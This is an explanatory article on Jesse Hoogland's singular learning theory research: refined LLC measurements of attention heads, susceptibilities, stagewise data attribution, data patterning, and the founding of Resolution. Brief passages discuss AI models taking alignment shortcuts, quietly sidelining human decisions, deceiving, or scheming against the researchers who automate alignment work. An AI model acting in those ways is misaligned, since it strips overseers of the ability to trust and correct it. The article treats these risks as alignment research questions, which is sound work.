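A single LLC for a whole model cannot show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore let the sampler move only the weights of one attention head and kept the rest fixed. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text from the training data, or do both at once. They call the resulting measure the refined LLC.

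The team measured the refined LLC of all 16 attention heads in the same two-layer language model throughout training. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the functions the team had separately identified for the heads. For example, induction heads fell into one group and heads that had memorised common phrases into another. In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC tended to have memorised more phrases, while heads with simple rules had lower values. On AXRP, Hoogland said that other techniques could probably sort the heads too.

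A test on computer code gives stronger evidence, because the team had a reason to expect a particular result. Code repeats names and syntax, which makes induction useful, but it contains few of the phrases common in ordinary prose. The refined LLC on code should therefore rise for induction heads and fall for phrase-memorising ones, and it did. It also separated two induction heads that had looked almost identical on general text. When the team ablated (disabled) each head to see which predictions got worse, the head with the higher value on code mattered more for punctuation and other syntax.

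Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit they had not known about. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps between them, such as an opening and closing bracket. To see what happened to the simplest multigrams as the model trained, the team measured each head's refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. From about LM3, the first layer's multigram heads seemed to lose information about these sequences while the second layer's heads gained it. The team suspected that the first-layer heads had begun to pass information forward.

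The team tested this on nested brackets. In a phrase like ("yes"), the model has to close the quotation mark before the bracket. They disrupted only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to a second-layer head that specialises in brackets. By the end of training, this increased the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. Some individual multigrams had also moved from the first layer to the second. The team called this arrangement the multigram circuit.

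Hoogland said on AXRP that the change in the learning coefficient first gave the researchers a reason to look, but that they still needed ablations to verify that the heads were coordinating. He added that they did not fully understand even this small model. Wang led the project and identified the circuit, with some contribution from Murfet, who had proposed refining the LLC. Hoogland led the classification of the heads and did the clustering.

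### Structure that disappears

Researchers who examine only the finished network will miss any structure that formed and later vanished. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a clear case of this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They again trained transformers on the regression task, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list, whose length ranged from one rule to 32,768. A model could learn ridge regression, which works for any rule, or it could memorise the list and identify which rule best fitted the examples. The second method is more accurate on the training distribution but worse on new rules.

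For lists of intermediate length, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised solution. Their error on new rules fell and later rose again. A preference for simplicity would explain why the general method appeared first, and a preference for accuracy would explain the later shift, but neither would explain both. Carroll and colleagues proposed that the balance between loss and complexity shifts during training, as it does in the free energy formula when n grows, and their LLC estimates supported this. The result also shows that the later solution can generalise worse, even when it has the lower training loss.

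### How accurate are the estimates?

All these studies rely on the SGLD sampler, and nobody has proved that it works on networks like these. Existing theorems about SGLD usually require that the gradient not grow too quickly as the weights move away from a minimum. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show that even deep linear networks violate this condition. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in turn, so they can compute only linear functions, but their loss landscapes are singular.

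Deep linear networks make a good test of methods for estimating λ, because mathematicians have worked out their exact λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling algorithms on such networks with up to about 100 million weights. Each algorithm could give accurate estimates on average at some step size, but plain SGLD often diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. The best overall was a version of SGLD that uses RMSProp to adjust the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by complexity.

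Its failures were also easier to notice, because it produced impossible values or none at all when the step size was too large. On a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could instead return plausible but wrong numbers without obvious warning. The exact λ of that language model is unknown, so the comparison shows only that one sampler is more stable. Deep linear networks are only one class of singular model, and good results on them don't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for another class, quadratic networks, and reports that the LLC followed the emergence of generalisation during training.

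Researchers still choose the sampler's settings partly by judgement. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes tuning the sampler on deep linear networks, then using the resulting range of settings for other measurements. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varied by a factor of 300 between experiments. The procedure in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings when the sampled loss spikes, keeps drifting or settles at different levels in different runs. The procedure's robustness remains a question for future work.

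Measurements during training have a further problem, because the formula assumes that w* is a minimum and a network halfway through training is usually still moving downhill. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a straight slope with no curvature, the standard estimate is negative because the sampler finds lower losses than the one it started from. The size of the estimate depends on how far the sampler is allowed to move. Cai instead uses the variance of the sampled losses, which doesn't require a baseline. This variance still responds to the slope, and it needs correcting for the noise that small batches add. In five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, this noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training. The raw variance fell from then on, whereas the corrected measure reached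 a low point in mid-training and then rose, so an apparent developmental trend can depend on the details of the estimator.

### Language models with billions of parameters

The largest models on which Hoogland has helped test the LLC belong to Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. No exact λ is available at this size, so they compared their LLC estimates with how far they could compress each model.

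SLT suggests that a model with a lower λ can be described with less precise weights. For a tolerated rise in loss ε, the number of bits needed per weight should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε). Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher LLC estimates generally needed more values, and linear fits had an R² of 0.98 over the checkpoints they included. Hoogland contributed to the implementation, analysis, writing and figures.

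This is useful evidence that the estimate measures something real in large models. But both quantities rose during training, so they would correlate strongly whether or not one explained the other. The fits also left out some checkpoints. The team acknowledged that the estimates were sensitive to the settings and probably differed from the true λ.

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more demanding comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used interventions to identify a circuit that matches brackets in Pythia-1B. The circuit involves 26 of the model's 144 components. They then measured the geometry around each component at 154 checkpoints and compared it with the effect of disabling that component.

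They found that the usual sampler, at standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate was hardly local. When they increased γ enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull towards w*. This suggests another explanation for the compression result. Rounding weights until the loss rises by 0.5 is also a large change, so the estimates may have tracked compressibility because both measure robustness to such changes, even if neither is close to λ.

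Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to weights that preserved the predictions. At the end of training, components with a higher LLC estimate tended to matter more for matching brackets, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the group had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Within the restricted region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. The next correction was typically about 0.03% of it at the setting the group checked. This weakens Hoogland and van Wingerden's practical case against curvature, but not their mathematical examples. The estimate also kept growing as the group raised the inverse temperature, so it never settled on one number that could serve as λ. It kept growing because the model had no clear division between directions that mattered and directions that didn't. The usual sampler still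 had some use, since its wide-ranging estimate tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the local measures did.

The comparison over time matters most for the agenda, because its proponents hoped to use changes in geometry to find where a new structure was forming. Changes in a component's total curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance and 0.50 with the typical change across all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. Ji and colleagues also counted the directions in which each component's weights were tightly constrained. This count was more specific to the individual component, but for components in the bracket circuit, changes in the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance. These components became more important by acting more strongly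 along directions that were already constrained, so the count barely reflected this increase.

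## From observing training to shaping it, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 Hoogland and his collaborators hoped to detect new structure as it formed, so that developers would know when to step in. By 2025 they had the more direct aim of choosing training data that would produce the right structure in the first place. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with Hoogland as one of three joint first authors, gave the reasons.

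### Alignment as a choice of data

They argue that training data shapes a network's behaviour through its internal structure. A network's loss is an average over its training examples, so changing the examples changes the loss landscape. The landscape and the optimiser together determine the path of training, and therefore the internal structure the network acquires. That structure determines what the network does with inputs unlike any in its training data.

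Most alignment methods act only on the first link. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or reward it for answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland pointed out that these methods are ordinary deep learning techniques with different data. For example, developers get a reasoning model if they replace the human preferences in RLHF with automatic checks on maths and code. Because developers don't understand the later links, they can't be sure how a change in the data will affect behaviour in new situations.

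Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that even a perfect specification might not be enough. Suppose only fully aligned behaviour gives the lowest possible loss. A model that takes a shortcut, following the specification in most cases but getting some edge cases wrong, will have a slightly higher loss but may be much simpler. If its loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 100, the shortcut has the lower free energy until there are about 1.4 million training examples. The rarer the edge cases, the less they add to the average loss, and the more training examples it takes for the aligned model to have the lower free energy.

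Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the regression study by Carroll and others as evidence that SGD behaves similarly, but in that study the simple solution that came first was also the one that worked on new rules. We can't tell from λ alone whether a preference for simplicity will help or harm.

Some patterns in the data may also be dangerous in themselves. A capable model might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and start to sideline people without openly contradicting them. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the model's own actions affect the data it learns from.

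The position paper answers two objections, one of which is that trial and error has worked so far and will continue to work. Hoogland and his co-authors reply with the history of the steam engine, which he told at more length in his talk. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, which Hoogland compared to more interpretable designs, guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities. But engineers were moving to higher pressures, and he argued that they needed thermodynamics to understand what they were doing. By his account, thermodynamics took two to five decades to arrive, and until then people had to rely on the valves and the iron. The comparison is a good argument for developing a theory, but it gives little reason to expect that the theory will arrive in time.

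The other objection is that nobody will ever understand neural networks well enough. The authors reply that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, have already found a lot of interpretable structure in large models. They concede that it may still be impossible to understand networks as well as safety requires.

### Measuring the response to data

To measure the connection between data and structure, the group borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. In their work, it describes how much some property of a network responds to a small change in the data.

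If we make one kind of text count slightly more, the posterior moves towards weights that predict this text well. If some other quantity tends to be low at those weights, its average falls. The size of the fall depends on the covariance between that quantity and how well the text is predicted, which measures how they vary together over nearby weights. Researchers can therefore estimate the response by sampling weights around the existing network, without retraining it.

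For an attention head, the property is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights move. For example, a sampler might visit four nearby settings of a head, which raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At these settings, the loss on token A exceeds the overall loss by 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The covariance of the two lists is 0.025, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.025. Changes that damage the head also make token A harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. If the second list ran from 1.6 down to 1.0, the susceptibility would be +0.025, and the head would seem to suppress the token.

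A Bayesian influence function uses the same calculation to relate two training examples. The sampler moves all the weights, and the covariance is between the losses on the two examples. A negative influence means counting one example more heavily lowers the loss on the other. Classical influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist where the loss landscape is flat, whereas a covariance can be estimated anywhere.

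In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang, Hoogland and a fourth author tested susceptibilities on the two-layer, three-million-weight language model from the earlier studies. They took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and estimated the susceptibility of all 16 attention heads to each token. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation.

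The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads in the induction circuit from all the others, and it did so in four independently trained models. The tokens with the strongest values on the induction side were repetitions of earlier text. A third component corresponded more loosely to the heads that match brackets.

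The analysis had no information about what the heads do, so this is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real structure. But the researchers could recognise the circuit because they already knew it. In an unfamiliar model, it would be easy to overlook a pattern that explains only 0.4% of the variance. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components to be enough for larger models, which learn more complicated patterns. Cost is less of an obstacle, since measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost them about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. They also acknowledge that they don't understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results, which matters more given the trouble Ji and colleagues later had with the sampler on Pythia-1B.

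The covariance formula holds whether or not a model is singular, so its success doesn't confirm Watanabe's theorems. Similarly, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob values the experiments but regards them as thermodynamic interpretations of machine learning, not as validations of SLT proper.

### Influence that changes sign

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* studies when an example matters during training, which a single measurement at the end can't show. Jin Hwa Lee and Matthew Smith ran most of the experiments. Hoogland conceived the project, developed the theoretical framework and led the research.

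The theory concerns a posterior moving from region A to region B. When a share p of the probability is still on A, the covariance between two examples' losses gains an extra term equal to p(1 − p) times the product of the two losses' changes from A to B. This term is largest when p = 1/2. Suppose B lowers the loss on one example by 0.4 and raises it on another by 0.2. The extra term is then 0.25 × (−0.4) × 0.2 = −0.02, which adds 0.02 to the influence. If the influence was −0.01 in both regions, it becomes +0.01 halfway through the transition, so a helpful example becomes harmful.

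Lee and colleagues looked for such changes in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of living things. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn, and this effect peaked as the network made the distinction. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar curve. In another test, the team removed the dog example for only 100 epochs at a time. This helped the network learn about the cat most around epoch 6,000, when the measured influence also peaked.

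The experiment shows convincingly that influence depends on timing. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because the team also derived the sign changes from the equations for gradient-based training of this network, without using a posterior.

In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, the influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to strengthen after 128 training steps and peaked at about 30,000. To test whether timing matters, the team then trained a model with three million weights and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for 500 steps, choosing a different window in each run. In the earliest windows, the increase delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it changed little. After step 4,000, it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000, compared with about 7,000 in the unmodified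 run. All the runs had the same initial weights and order of data, which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much the best window varies between models.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

If researchers know how structure responds to data, they can work backwards from the structure they want to the data that would produce it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) show how to do this. Hoogland is not an author, but he had helped set the goal in the position paper, and in his talk he hoped that researchers might one day "design data lasers for neural networks".

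The calculation solves a set of linear equations. Suppose one extra unit of computer code raises measurement A by 2 and measurement B by 1, while one extra unit of legal text raises A by 1 and B by 2. To raise A by 3 and leave B unchanged, we add two units of code and remove one unit of legal text. With thousands of kinds of data there are usually many solutions, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest change that works. The equations are accurate only for small changes, because the responses shift as the data change.

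They first targeted the induction circuit in the same three-million-parameter language model. They used the second component from Baker and colleagues' analysis to pick out the relevant tokens, then trained four models with each of four weightings. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly. Models with the normal weighting typically had one induction head, while those with the fourfold weighting often had three. Anyone who knew that induction heads predict repeated text could have guessed the direction of the result. The extra weight also applied throughout training, including the later period when Lee and colleagues had found that it helps.

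In the second, more impressive experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. They left out of the training data every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so a model could get a perfect score on that data either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Other researchers had shown that models trained on this task learn one rule or the other, depending partly on their architecture and random initial weights. The data alone therefore don't determine which rule a model learns. Hoogland had argued in his talk that data matter most, because different architectures often learn similar representations from the same data.

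To steer which rule models learn, Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. They then added more of the kinds of strings whose effect differed between the two, using only strings that both rules classify identically. The table gives the average accuracy of 100 newly trained models on the strings omitted from training, which can be classified correctly by checking the nesting but not by counting.

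| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings expected to make nesting more complex | 0.004 |
| Extra strings expected to make counting more complex | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, and the first made all 100 models count. The second worked for an unexpected reason. The method predicted that the extra strings would raise the LLC of the counting models, but they lowered the LLC of all the models, especially those that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for the linear approximation.

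Rohan Hitchcock and others ran a related test in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn about these paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. When the team retrained the model with more of these sparse grids, it learned faster.

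These models are tiny compared with frontier systems, and the targets were induction heads, brackets and paths, which researchers could define exactly and check. To make a model honest, they would first need a reliable way to measure honesty inside it. The bracket method also required finished models of both kinds. For honesty, researchers would need both honest and deceptive models and a way to tell them apart, and that is much of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

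### From Timaeus to Resolution

In late 2024, Hoogland told AXRP that Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus tried to scale the tools up to frontier models as quickly as possible. He also made the case for SLT to a wider audience on the podcast Manifold, in an interview recorded for the documentary *Dreamers and Doomers*.

Hoogland helped to found Resolution, originally called Sequent, which has a broader purpose. His co-founders are Murfet, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute; and two members of the institute's alignment team. Resolution does not give Hoogland a title in its announcement. Research directors will run their own areas and report to Irving. The founders hope to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

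The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is giving the organisation $160 million, more than a thousand times what Timaeus had when it launched. According to Resolution, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI use and small or medium experiments, but not for large training runs. Coefficient Giving, the only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

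The founders no longer expect SLT to be enough by itself. They write that it "might give us the knobs" of training, by showing when to intervene, but not the right settings for them. In the bracket experiment, for example, Wang and Murfet could push models towards either rule, but they had to know which one they wanted. Knowing this is easy with brackets but much harder when a system is doing work that people can't evaluate.

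The founders hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge such work. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Debate may have a safe outcome in theory that training never reaches in practice, and the founders want to use learning theory to work out when this will happen. They also plan to work on game theory and the mathematics of what models know. They say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they want several in one organisation, where researchers can use partial success in one area to fill a gap in another.

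### Can theory arrive in time?

Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models. They plan to respond by automating much of the research. Coding agents can now run experiments, and frontier models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. The founders think theory suits automation especially well, because researchers can check both whether an AI's idea follows from the mathematics and whether experiments support it.

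Mathematical proof gives less protection in Hoogland's field than this suggests. A proof about Bayesian learning doesn't show that SGD behaves the same way. Experiments can help settle whether it does, but an automated researcher could easily tune the sampler until the expected pattern appeared. The founders say their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt.

A more general problem is that good research requires judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and in mid-2026 the founders thought AI systems had much less of it than the best human researchers. Mistakes of judgment are hard to catch, so the founders plan to have experienced people direct the work and models from different developers check one another. They also expect a failure noticed in one research area to serve as a warning to the others. Even so, they are "not confident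 that automation will work in time", and say this would be true even if none of the AI systems were scheming against them.

If the research turns up only obstacles, the founders intend to publish them as evidence that alignment is hard. One reason they did not join an AI company is that they think it will be easier to raise the alarm from outside.
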